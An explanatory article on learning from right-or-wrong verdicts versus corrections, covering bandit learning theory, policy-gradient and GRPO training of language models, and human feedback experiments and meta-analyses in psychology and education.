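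Most learners can apply what they learn from one item to others, so they need fewer verdicts. Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026) study this for items drawn at random in *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*. In an older method, the learner guesses among all *k* classes and keeps only the correct guesses, so it needs about *k* verdicts for each labelled example. In their method, the learner uses its early correct guesses to learn a shortlist of about *k*/2 classes for each item, guesses only within that shortlist, and repeats the process until one class remains. They proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples a learner needs depends on how many alternatives remain for each item when the answers to all the others are known. A pupil who knows that a word ends in either "-ible" or "-able" learns as much from a verdict as from a correction, however many misspellings are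 possible.

Daniely and Halbertal found that when no rule is perfect, a learner given verdicts makes only about √*k* times as many mistakes, beyond those of the best rule, as one given labels. For random items, Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* that as the learner aims for greater accuracy, it needs at most a constant factor more verdicts than labels. The number of classes affects only a fixed number of examples needed at the start. But their guarantee puts that number at around *k*⁹, or 134 million for eight classes, so it is of little use to anyone with an ordinary amount of data.

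These counts leave out the time it takes to give each kind of feedback. As Hanneke and colleagues point out, a person can answer "Is this an image of a horse?" much faster than they can choose the right label from a long list. If a verdict gives a fifth as much information as a label but takes a tenth of the time, collecting verdicts gives the learner twice as much information per hour.

### How a verdict changes a language model

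A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of at least about 32,000, so there are more than 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token answers, too many to try one at a time. Verdicts are useful here only because pretraining has already made some right answers fairly probable. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average to find a right answer, however many wrong ones exist.

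The update rule for reinforcement learning, *h*(*x*, *y*) · ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*), follows from a short calculation. For a single request, leave out the *x*. The model's average reward is the sum over all possible answers of

*p*(*y*) · *h*(*y*).

The parameters affect the probabilities but not the verdicts, so the direction that raises the average fastest is the sum of *h*(*y*) · ∇*p*(*y*). Nobody can add this up over 10⁴⁵ answers. But the rules of calculus give ∇*p*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) · ∇ log *p*(*y*), which turns the sum into

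*p*(*y*) · *h*(*y*) · ∇ log *p*(*y*).

This is an average over the model's answers, weighted by how often the model writes each one. A program can therefore estimate it by having the model write a few answers, scoring each and averaging the results. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) credits this method, called the policy gradient, to Williams (1992) and Sutton and colleagues (2000).

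Practical versions subtract an average score from every reward. This doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and the subtracted number cancels out on average. But it usually makes the estimate less erratic.

According to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), learning from demonstrations is the special case of the same formula in which the answers come from a fixed collection and every answer scores 1. A demonstration adds an answer that the model might never have written itself.

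In a popular version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers each problem several times. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer scores 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25/0.43, about −0.58.

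Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the resulting update equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. For groups of eight, their formulas give these values:

| Right answers | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer | Multiplier on the update |
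|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of over 215,000 problems with known success rates. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems with no right answer had a correlation of −0.86 with the model's relative performance during training, though this may partly be because weaker models fail more often. Some developers avoid wasted updates by discarding uninformative groups and sampling others, but the model still learns nothing from problems it never solves, where a correction would help most.

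A single success gets the highest score in the table, but *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that it may be a lucky guess. If it is, the verdict is still accurate, but training strongly reinforces the bad reasoning that came before the right answer.

### Which part of the answer deserves the credit

A verdict on a whole answer doesn't identify which steps were good, which is known as the credit assignment problem. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, so if a 200-token solution is marked wrong because of an arithmetic slip in one token, training makes the 199 correct tokens less likely too.

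Comparing many answers partly solves this. Suppose the two right answers in the group with two right answers, and three of the wrong ones, convert the units first. The conversion step gets a total score of 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.73. A slip that occurs only in the other three wrong answers gets about −1.73, and an opening phrase that all eight share gets zero. But a pointless remark that appears only in the two right answers gets +3.46, and cancelling that out takes further groups.

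Developers can also score each step separately. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) does this for models that find a route through a network, where a program can easily check whether each step follows a real connection. In mathematics and coding, it is harder to tell whether a half-finished answer is on the right track, so *RAPID* (2025) rewards only the finished answer. A stronger model can also give feedback on every token by supplying the probabilities it would have given. This can replace one verdict with hundreds of corrections, but *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cautions that many of them push the parameters in nearly the same direction, so the number of tokens overstates how much the model learns.

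More bits don't always mean more useful learning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) notes that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, whereas a demonstration carries many, most of them about wording that is irrelevant to the task. The paper hypothesizes that a model with very few adjustable parameters learns better from rewards than from demonstrations because it doesn't have to learn the irrelevant wording.

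### Keeping the model near its starting point

Training on rewards alone can pull a model far from the fluent text it learned in pretraining. Developers often add a penalty for drift. In the form given in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), training maximises the average, over the model's own answers, of

*R*(*y*) − *β* · log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)).

Here *R* is the reward, *p*₀ is the starting model's probability for the answer, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models match and positive otherwise.

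The best possible model has a simple formula:

*p**(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) · e^(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, use this formula to rewrite *R* in terms of *p**. The objective becomes *β* log *Z* minus *β* times the divergence of *p* from *p**. The first part is fixed, and the second is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *p**.

For a model that starts by answering correctly a quarter of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, the formula gives a success rate of 48% when *β* is 1, 71% when *β* is 0.5 and over 99.9% when *β* is 0.1. The probability of each right answer rises by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The formula holds for any score, including the predicted ratings used in RLHF, so a wrong answer with a high score gains by the same factor as a right answer with that score.

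An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, whatever its reward. If the only right answer starts with a probability of one in a million, the formula with *β* at 0.1 would raise it to about 2%. But the model has only about one chance in 125,000 of writing that answer in eight attempts, and no verdict can reward the answer until the model writes it. A person who knew the answer could show it to the model.

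## Laboratory experiments that withhold feedback from people

The calculations about verdicts and corrections assume that the learner has no other way to check its answers. People can see, hear and feel what they do, so an experimenter who wants to know whether they need feedback must first stop them from getting it themselves. Around 1930 the psychologist Edward Thorndike did this by blindfolding his subjects.

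### Drawing lines blindfolded

Thorndike asked people to draw a four-inch line hundreds of times without seeing any of their attempts. He had long believed that repetition by itself strengthens a habit. If so, the lengths that people drew most often at the start should have become more common. According to Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, they did not, and the lines didn't usually become more alike either. People did improve when Thorndike told them how long each line was. He concluded that repetition matters mainly because it gives feedback a chance to work, and admitted he had been wrong.

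The people in this experiment could feel how far their hand had moved, but they couldn't find out what four inches felt like. Movement researchers call the missing information "knowledge of results", meaning information from an outside source about the outcome of an attempt.

In 1932 Trowbridge and Cason compared several kinds of feedback given to people drawing a three-inch line. A student presentation, *why is quantitative feedback usually superior to qualitative*, lists the four conditions. The first group heard nothing after each line. The second heard a nonsense syllable, which controlled for the effect of hearing any sound. The third heard "right" if the line was within an eighth of an inch of the target and "wrong" if it wasn't. The fourth heard the direction and size of the error in eighths of an inch, as Hanover College's *Motor Learning and Knowledge of Results* (2001) explains.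 The fourth group became the most accurate. The third improved less, and the first two did not improve.

A verdict helped less here because "wrong" doesn't indicate whether to draw a shorter or longer line, whereas "five eighths too long" does. If someone's lines average half an inch too long, with a standard deviation of half an inch, only about one line in eight will be judged "right" and the rest "wrong".

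Thorndike noticed a related imbalance in experiments where people responded to each word in a long list with a number or another word. They tended to repeat answers he called "right", but calling an answer "wrong" did not seem to make them less likely to repeat it. He took this as evidence that punishment hardly works. Hearst suggests that the comparison may have been unfair, because "right" identifies the answer while "wrong" rules out only one possibility.

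Thorndike's verdicts also taught people things that he had not marked as right. In one experiment, he arbitrarily called a single guess right and the guesses before and after it wrong. People later repeated the wrong guesses more often the closer they had been to the right one. Later research confirmed this only for guesses that came just after the right one. This effect is a human version of the credit assignment problem, in which praise for one thing also strengthens whatever happened nearby. In another experiment, Thorndike showed people two cards with lines of equal length and asked them to choose the card with the longer lines. He said "right" whenever they chose a card with a small inkblot. He excluded everyone who noticed the pattern, but the rest still came to choose the inkblot more often, while insisting that they were judging length. Hearst adds that researchers now doubt whether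 people in such experiments are really unaware of what they are learning.

### Verdicts and corrections in word learning

Someone who has forgotten a foreign word has far more possibilities to choose from than a blindfolded person drawing a line, who can respond to "wrong" by trying a longer or shorter one. In *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?*, Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues (2005) tested 258 people on 20 words of Luganda, a language spoken in Uganda. Everyone saw each word with its English translation twice, for six seconds each time. Most people then took two practice tests, typing the English for each Luganda word. After each answer, the computer showed some of them the right translation for five seconds and told others only whether they had been correct. The rest saw a blank screen for five seconds or moved straight on to the next word. A final test without feedback followed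 a week later.

When people had got a word wrong or left it blank on the first practice test, seeing the right answer raised their recall a week later by 494% compared with getting no feedback. Seeing only "correct" or "incorrect" helped no more than getting no feedback, and people who saw only this did slightly worse on the second practice test than on the first.

The verdicts probably gave these learners little new information. A person who can't think of any answer learns nothing from "incorrect", and a person who offers a wrong English word still has thousands of others to choose from. People could also often tell which of their answers were doubtful. On the final test, they were right 15% of the time when their confidence was very low and 90% of the time when it was very high. But knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find the right one.

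Feedback of any kind made little difference a week later when people had answered correctly on the first practice test, even if they had been unsure. This may explain why some earlier experiments found no benefit from feedback. Pashler and colleagues describe two, from 1962 and 1972, in which people read a text with questions in it. Both pooled the right and wrong answers, and people seem to have made few errors, so feedback had little to correct.

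The result is strong evidence that learners who forget a word need to see it again, but weaker evidence that they need feedback, because the people who got corrections also saw every translation two more times. No group studied the list again for the same amount of time. Showing the translations again, regardless of what the learner had typed, might have helped as much.

### Frequent results during practice

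Trowbridge and Cason's experiment, like most early work on movement, measured accuracy during practice with feedback, not on a later retention test. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that what helps during training may not help later.

Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed the experiments on knowledge of results in 1984 and found only a few with a retention test. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army by Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), summarises the surprising results of those few. In two experiments, people learned to move a handle a set distance. One group heard a result after every movement and the other after every tenth movement, and each person heard ten results in total. The first group was more accurate during practice, but the second was more accurate on a later day, when nobody heard any results. The second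 group had also made ten times as many movements, so the extra practice could explain its advantage.

Schmidt and Shapiro removed that flaw. They had 48 students push a slide along a track, reversing direction twice and aiming to take exactly 550 milliseconds. Students in one group made 102 attempts and were told their time after each. Those in another also made 102 attempts but were told their time only after every third one. Those in a third group made 34 attempts and were told their time after each. Two days later, the students who had been told a third of their times made slightly smaller errors than the others, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Withholding two thirds of the feedback had not measurably harmed them.

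Delaying the results had a clearer effect. In another experiment, 72 students each made 140 attempts at a movement that should take one second. They all saw every one of their times on a graph, either after each attempt or in batches after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. During practice, the average error (measured as consistent overshooting or undershooting) rose with the length of the wait, from 22 milliseconds for students who saw each result at once to 52 for those who saw their results after every 15 attempts. The groups did about equally well on a test ten minutes later. Schmidt and Shapiro report that two days later, the students who had waited longer for their results did better.

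They explained this with what became known as the guidance hypothesis. *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, by Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, tested a version in which feedback helps learners when they use it to reduce their errors and harms them when they come to rely on it. A student who hears "40 milliseconds too slow" after every attempt can adjust the next one without paying attention to how the movement felt. A student who must wait for the result has a reason to notice the feel and guess the time. When the results stop, only the second student can still detect a drift away from the target. The hypothesis matters to the army because soldiers practise shooting with good feedback and may later have to shoot through dust or smoke, unable to see whether they hit.

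Frequent feedback may also encourage people to correct errors that are only random variation. Suppose a student's aim is exactly right and her times vary randomly around the target with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. If she adjusts her aim after each attempt by the full amount of the last miss, each time contains two random errors, the current one and the previous one, which she is correcting for. This raises the standard deviation by a factor of √2, to about 28 milliseconds, even though the feedback is accurate. Schmidt and Shapiro's students were slightly less consistent during practice when they saw each result immediately, but the difference could have been due to chance.

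One test of the guidance hypothesis is to make learners judge their own errors. Hogan and Yanowitz found in 1978 that people who had to guess each result before hearing it stayed accurate when they no longer heard the results, while others got steadily worse. But the guessers were still guessing during the test, which might have kept them alert. Schmidt and Shapiro repeated the experiment with 64 students, separately varying whether they guessed during practice and during the test. Ten minutes after practice, guessing at either stage had made no reliable difference.

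The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from Winstein and Schmidt (1990). According to Texas Wesleyan University's *motor learning fundamentals*, people who heard all their results improved faster than people who heard only some, but did worse later when nobody heard any. But Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list the paper's first experiment among several studies in which full feedback did no harm to learning. They also cite a study in which reduced feedback didn't slow people's improvement during practice, and they call the question of how often to give feedback controversial.

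Some of the disagreement may come from differences between skills. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) had people make slalom movements on a ski simulator and found that frequent feedback helped. *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing* had suggested that getting results less often helps people learn the rhythm of a movement but makes it harder to learn its exact duration. Age may also matter. Wilkes and co-authors report that getting results after every attempt usually harms adults' learning, but that typically developing children do not benefit from getting them less often.

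The guidance hypothesis is therefore plausible for simple movements but doesn't hold everywhere. It also gives little support to the idea that people can learn without feedback, because these experiments are about how often to give feedback to learners who get some. The students who heard a third of their results still heard 34 of them, and the students who waited eventually saw all 140.

### Learning without reward or feedback

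Animal research had already separated learning from performance. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put hungry rats in a maze with many dead ends, once a day for over two weeks. Some rats always found food at the end and made fewer and fewer errors. Some never found food and improved only a little. The rest first found food on the eleventh day, and by the next day they made about as few errors as the rats that had always found it. Such a sudden drop in errors is hard to explain unless they had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to hurry to the end.

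This shows that rats can learn without a reward, but not that they can learn without information about their mistakes. A rat that enters a dead end finds a wall whether or not there is food, which gives it feedback on the turn it has just taken. In that respect, the rats had more feedback than the blindfolded people.

In 1996, Saffran, Aslin and Newport came closer to removing feedback by playing eight-month-old infants two minutes of a synthetic voice. It repeated four made-up words, such as "bidaku" and "golabu", in random order and without pauses, so only the order of the syllables marked where words began and ended. Inside a word, "bi" was always followed by "da". After a word, any of the other three could come next, so each possible next syllable had a probability of about one third. Afterwards, the infants listened longer to sequences that crossed a boundary between words than to the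 words, which suggests that they could tell the two apart. During the two minutes, they had given no responses that anyone could have judged right or wrong.

The infants picked up a regularity in unlabelled data, as Reber's adults had done with strings of letters, so their learning is another counterexample to the claim that all learning needs feedback. But using a language takes much more than telling familiar sounds from less familiar ones, and the infants did not have to know what any of the words meant.

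*Flexible structure learning under uncertainty* (Wang, Gates and colleagues, 2023) compared how adults learned sequences with and without feedback. They saw streams of unfamiliar symbols, with the symbols shown one at a time. Only two symbols could follow any given symbol, one 80% of the time and the other 20%. At the end of each stream, people chose the symbol they expected next. They did this 1,380 times over four days. The researchers then tested everyone without feedback and counted as learners those who scored at least ten percentage points above random guessing.

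| Feedback during training | Learners | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict after every choice | 17 of 18 | 33.2 |
| Score after every 60 choices | 13 of 18 | 23.5 |
| None | 12 of 15 | 19.0 |
| Random verdicts | 10 of 18 | 8.6 |

Most people learned the sequence without feedback, so feedback was not necessary for this task, but they improved much more with accurate feedback after every choice. A score at the end of each block was not reliably better than no feedback. Random feedback was worse than none, though the difference was only just larger than chance might produce. Someone who trusts a random "incorrect" has a reason to abandon a good guess.

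Feedback also changed how people answered. Without it, they tended to choose each symbol about as often as it appeared, picking the likelier one 80% of the time. This strategy gives the right answer 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Always picking the likelier symbol is right 80% of the time, and people who received accurate feedback moved towards that strategy. So even people who had learned the probabilities from the material alone used them less effectively without feedback.

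They could learn the probabilities because the streams contained so much information. Each stream had 9 to 13 symbols, and a person saw around 14,000 transitions from one symbol to the next during training. People in the "no feedback" group got none on the choices they recorded, but anyone who silently guessed the next symbol found out half a second later whether the guess was right. This is close to the way a language model learns from text, and it raises the same question about whether to call it feedback.

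Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which the two possible symbols had probabilities of 60% and 40%, with a score after every block. The average gain was 4.6 points, compared with 23.5 with the original probabilities, and only 5 of 18 people learned. Making the pattern less predictable therefore reduced learning far more than removing the scores did.

### Fine judgements of sight and sound

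Practice without feedback often fails when the task is to see a barely visible difference. In 1997, Herzog and Fahle tested people on a vernier task, which involves judging whether one line is slightly to the left or right of another. *Spatial Frequency Tuning and Transfer of Perceptual Learning for Motion Coherence* (Asher, Romei and Hibbard, 2019) describes the experiment's six groups. Nearly everyone who got feedback after each judgement improved. Results varied widely among people who got no feedback. Most did not change and some got worse, so the group did not improve on average. Random feedback produced no learning, and feedback on only half of the errors produced some learning.

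In an experiment by Herzog and Fahle, one group heard only the percentage of correct answers at the end of each block. They improved about as much as people who were told after every judgement whether it was right. A percentage doesn't show people which judgements were wrong, so it can't correct particular mistakes. Herzog and Fahle concluded that feedback must also do something other than teach the right answer to each item. It might, for example, help people decide whether to keep their present way of looking.

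Asher and colleagues had 24 people watch moving blobs and judge whether the overall motion was to the left or right. Half of them heard a high tone after a correct answer and a low tone after an error. Over ten days, the group with tones improved steadily, while the group without tones showed no reliable change. The researchers concluded that feedback was necessary for learning in their procedure.

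That is a reasonable description of ten days with this task, but the evidence has two weak points. First, they analysed the groups separately instead of testing whether one had improved more than the other. A change can be reliable in one small group and not in another even if the two groups differ little. Second, they measured improvement while the tones were still sounding. In their second experiment, 30 new people trained with tones for five days and then took a test without them. The improvement didn't always carry over, even to the kind of motion people had practised. The screens were also different in the test, so the missing tones may not have been the cause. Still, some of the gain with feedback may have been better performance during practice and not lasting learning.

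In *Differences in the Time Course of Learning* (2013), Garcia, Kuai and Kourtzi asked people to judge whether patterns of dots looked like circles around a centre or rays coming out of it. When the two kinds of pattern were very similar, seven people who got no feedback did not improve reliably. Eight others, who had extra training blocks with feedback, improved a lot. But this second group also made 1,400 judgements per session, compared with 800 for the first, so the extra practice may account for part of the difference.

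People's need for feedback can vary even within one task. In an experiment described in *The Impact of Feedback on the Different Time Courses* (De Niear, Noel and Wallace, 2017), people saw a ring flash and heard a tone, and judged whether the two had happened together. At first, people accept a fairly wide range of delays as simultaneous. This range narrowed with practice in both groups, but without feedback the change came later and was brief. The delay that people most often judged simultaneous also moved closer to zero, but only in the group that received feedback. Exposure alone apparently made people more precise for a time, without removing their tendency to favour the wrong delay. The blindfolded line drawers had a similar problem, since a person can consistently draw lines of the wrong length.

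### Whether learners succeed by detecting their own errors

A common explanation for these mixed results is that people can manage without outside feedback when they can detect their own mistakes. Easy examples, their senses, or the structure of the material might let them do this. The rats could detect mistakes by running into walls, and the people watching symbols could see what came next. The blindfolded line drawers and most of the people doing the vernier task had no comparable way to check themselves.

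Hebbian models, in which connections between brain cells grow stronger when the cells are active together, can explain why easy examples help people learn without feedback. Asher and colleagues explain that the learner's own decision can then serve as the training signal. If someone decides "left", the connections that led to "left" get stronger, whether or not the decision was right. If every decision has an equally strong effect, 100 decisions at 85% accuracy give 85 pushes in the right direction and 15 in the wrong one, a net gain of 70. At 65% accuracy the net gain is 30, at 50% it is zero, and below 50% the learner gets steadily worse.

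This predicts that people will learn easy tasks without feedback but need it for hard ones. Liu and colleagues, whose work Asher and colleagues review, found this when they trained people for six days to see faint patterns. Feedback made little difference to people whose task was easy enough to keep their accuracy high, but was crucial for people with low accuracy. When the researchers mixed easy trials with hard ones, people learned without feedback.

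Other experiments haven't confirmed that easy trials are enough. Seitz and colleagues included easy examples in two visual tasks and found that people without feedback still failed to learn. Asher and colleagues mixed easy and hard trials and had expected both groups to improve. They suggest that using seven levels of difficulty made it hard for people to tell which trials were easy. People tend to be overconfident on hard trials and underconfident on easy ones, so they may give too much weight to wrong decisions and too little to right ones. On this view, learners need to be right most of the time and also know when they are right.

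That is a sensible revision, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because a researcher can explain either result afterwards by saying that people did or did not detect their errors. To avoid this circularity, the researcher would have to measure how well people judge their own answers before training, then use that to predict who will learn without feedback. The guidance experiments in which students guessed their own times come fairly close to this, but they varied the guessing instead of measuring who was good at it.

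*Motivation and Intelligence Drive Auditory Perceptual Learning* (Amitay, Halliday and colleagues, 2010) is a more awkward case. Listeners had to pick out the odd one of three tones, but during training all three tones were identical, so no answer was right. Some listeners saw praise on a random 10% of the 600 trials, some on 90%, and some on none. On a later test with real differences in pitch, only the group that saw praise on 10% of trials had improved on average.

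The praise contained no information about the listeners' answers, so it can't have corrected them. Amitay and colleagues think it kept people motivated. A little praise is believable when a task is very difficult, whereas constant praise is hard to believe and silence may be discouraging. Eight of the 31 listeners without feedback got worse, and they scored lower on a non-verbal intelligence test than the others in their group. Amitay and colleagues infer that the others were better at monitoring themselves, although the experiment didn't measure this directly. The overall difference between the groups was barely statistically significant, so the finding needs repeating.

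Random verdicts thus seem to have helped in this experiment and done harm in Wang and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the symbols had a real pattern, so a random "incorrect" could contradict something a person had rightly noticed, while the identical tones had no pattern to contradict. Experimenters who compare feedback with silence should still be careful, because some of the benefit may come from encouragement, and a group that hears nothing for hours has less reason to try.

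The Luganda words show another limit of the explanation. People usually knew which of their answers were doubtful, but they didn't improve without the right translations. Detecting an error helps only if the learner has a way to find a better answer. A rat can take the other turning, and a student who feels that her movement was slow can speed up, but someone who has forgotten the Luganda for "today" can't work it out from the feeling that her guess was wrong.

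### What short artificial tasks leave out

These experiments were all short. The infants in Saffran and colleagues' experiment listened for two minutes, and the longest experiment on people, the one with the moving blobs, lasted ten days. People who don't improve without feedback in ten days might still improve in a year, so these experiments can show practical necessity only for the amount of practice that people had. Retention beyond a week or so is also mostly unknown. Wang and colleagues retested ten people about four weeks after training and found that they kept most of their gain, but all ten came from the group that got scores after each block.

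Experimenters also remove the usual ways people check their work. Outside the laboratory, someone who needed to draw four-inch lines would take off the blindfold and use a ruler, and a language student would look up the word or ask someone. In the laboratory, people can't choose easier problems, seek out examples or stop to think about a puzzling result. An experiment can therefore show that people fail when they can't find out the answer, without showing that they need someone else to judge their attempts.

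In other ways, laboratory tasks are easier than real skills. Most of the visual ones offer two choices, so a person who guesses is right half the time, and being told that an answer is wrong also reveals the right one. The experimenter knows the correct answer and can supply it within seconds. A doctor choosing a treatment has many more options, and might learn only months later that the patient got worse, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Schmidt and Shapiro said they did not yet know whether their results would apply to more complex movements. A feedback schedule that suits a one-second arm movement also may not suit an essay, where the pupil must learn what a good result looks like as well as how to produce one.

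## Classroom studies and meta-analyses of feedback

Classroom studies cover tasks such as algebra homework and essays, which are longer and messier than the tasks in most laboratory experiments. On average, pupils who get feedback do better than pupils who get less of it or none, but the difference varies widely. In a sizeable minority of comparisons, the pupils who get feedback do worse.

Researchers combine such studies in a meta-analysis, which converts their results to a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to more precise results. The usual scale is the effect size *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If pupils with feedback average 64 marks, pupils without it average 60, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.4.

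In a class of thirty without feedback, the middle pupil has about 15 classmates ahead of her. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten marks, and she alone gets feedback with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, about 10 remain ahead. If everyone gets it, the class average rises by four marks, but her rank may not change.

### When feedback makes people worse

Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled 607 comparisons in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996). Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but performance fell in more than a third of the comparisons. Chance variation in small samples could not account for this many declines. Whether the feedback reported success or failure also made no difference on average.

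Researchers had seen negative results long before. *Feedback Interventions*, by Kluger and DeNisi, describes a mechanical device from before the computer age that showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were right. The psychologist Sidney Pressey reported in 1950 that the device improved learning in most cases but reduced the learning of Russian vocabulary. An influential 1956 review cited the improvement but ignored the negative result for Russian vocabulary.

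Kluger and DeNisi attribute the harm to where feedback directs attention. People compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only some gaps at a time. A pupil told to "check the sign in line three" thinks about the sum, but being told "you're brilliant" or "you're hopeless" makes her think about herself, which leaves less attention for the sum and may also upset her.

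*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) lists some of the comparisons behind this theory, drawn from 470 effects with an average of 0.38. Feedback that included praise had an average effect of 0.09, compared with 0.34 without praise. The effect was 0.08 when the threat to self-esteem was high and 0.47 when it was low. On very complex tasks, where people probably need feedback most, the effect was only 0.03, compared with 0.55 on simple ones.

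These patterns fit the theory but don't prove it. The experiments with praise may have differed from the others in many ways, and Kluger and DeNisi admit they have no good explanation for why the type of task matters. Many of the experiments also took place outside classrooms, and they measured performance rather than lasting learning.

### Why the estimate fell from 0.79 to 0.48

Hattie and Timperley's estimate of the average effect was much higher, at 0.79. An effect of that size would move the middle pupil ahead of all but about six classmates. They averaged the results of earlier meta-analyses instead of individual studies, and those results ranged from 0.12 for teachers' praise to 1.24 for feedback to special education students. One of the meta-analyses compared immediate feedback with delayed feedback instead of no feedback. The simple mean of the 13 averages in their table is about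 0.53, so the 0.79 must depend partly on something the table leaves out.

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, went back to the individual studies and kept 435, with 994 effects and about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55, which fell to 0.48 when they removed 35 extreme results. Some of those results were hardly believable. A meta-analysis of music as a reward had reported an effect of 11.98 for one small experiment, which would put the worst pupil in the rewarded group far ahead of the best pupil in the other group. Wisniewski and colleagues could not recalculate the figure because the experiment's report gave no standard deviations.

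They think the estimate fell mainly because they left out many studies, some with missing statistics and some that weren't about education or learning. They also avoided counting a study more than once when it appeared in several meta-analyses, and gave more weight to precise results.

The choice of statistical model doesn't explain the fall in the average effect. The later meta-analysis used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between studies and gives small studies more influence. Many of the small studies reported large effects, which raised the average. A fixed-effect model, which assumes a single true effect, would have given an average of 0.41.

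The average also depends on what the feedback contains:

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average *d* | Classmates still ahead of the middle pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 12 |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 10 |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 5 |

Wisniewski and colleagues' "corrective" category combines verdicts with corrections, so it can't show which of the two helped. High-information feedback also guides pupils in managing their own learning, such as their attention or motivation. The researchers infer that pupils benefit from understanding why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time. That is plausible, but a message that does all this is partly a new lesson, so the largest effects are the hardest to attribute to information about correctness. The table also covers only 319 of the 959 effects that remained after removing extreme ones.

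### How far to trust the average

The studies' results vary far more than chance would explain. If they had all measured the same true effect, a standard measure of their spread would have been about 958, but it was 5,771. This implies that about 83% of the variation comes from differences between the studies rather than from chance in sampling. Within each type of feedback, the figure is still between 69% and 81%, so a teacher can't expect the average effect of 0.48 from any particular type. The studies include kindergarten pupils, people learning handstands, and professors receiving feedback from their students.

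Weaker research designs also raised the average. Studies that tested pupils before and after a period of feedback, without a control group, had an average effect of 0.63, compared with 0.42 for controlled studies. Pupils usually improve over a term anyway, and without a control group, researchers can mistake that improvement for an effect of feedback.

Journals may also have been more likely to publish studies that found larger effects. The average effect was 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations, which students usually have to submit whatever they find. Without this bias, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average. Among the journal articles the scatter was lopsided, as it would be if small studies that found weak effects had gone unpublished. The dissertations showed no reliable sign of this. An average of around 0.4 therefore seems a safer guess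 than 0.48.

The evidence is also old. Its median publication year is 1985, and only 15% of the effects come from the last 15 years the analysis covers.

### Automated feedback on correctness

Computers make it easier to study verdicts apart from everything else a teacher does, because they can show every pupil the same message and nothing more. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* combines 70 effects from 40 studies. Verdicts alone had an average effect of 0.05, correct answers 0.32, and fuller feedback such as explanations 0.49. A later analysis by Cai and colleagues found the same order with higher averages of 0.23, 0.36 and 0.69, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), a German research summary. The 0.23 for verdicts comes from only seven studies.

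Mertens, Finn and Lindner (2022), in *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes*, combined direct and indirect comparisons. For example, if one experiment compares explanations with verdicts and another compares verdicts with no feedback, their results can be combined to estimate how explanations compare with no feedback. Across 77 experiments, verdicts were again the least effective type of feedback, both for remembering material and for applying it to new problems. This agrees with the experiment on Luganda words, where verdicts alone did not help.

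Verdicts should help more when there are only two options. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by the language model GPT-4o, and asked which was the human one. Participants began with some wrong ideas about how AI writes. Those who got a verdict after each pair became significantly more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. Those who got no verdicts made the most errors when they felt most confident.

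The experiment isolates the effect of correctness feedback, because random assignment determined who was told whether their answers were correct, and nobody received explanations. But the scores come from the practice session, so they don't show how much people would have remembered a week later.

In an experiment reported in *Supporting comprehension* (Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025), students read a text, took a practice test with or without feedback, and later answered new questions that required them to understand the text. Feedback did not measurably improve their final test scores. Feedback on one question may not help much with a different question, even about the same text.

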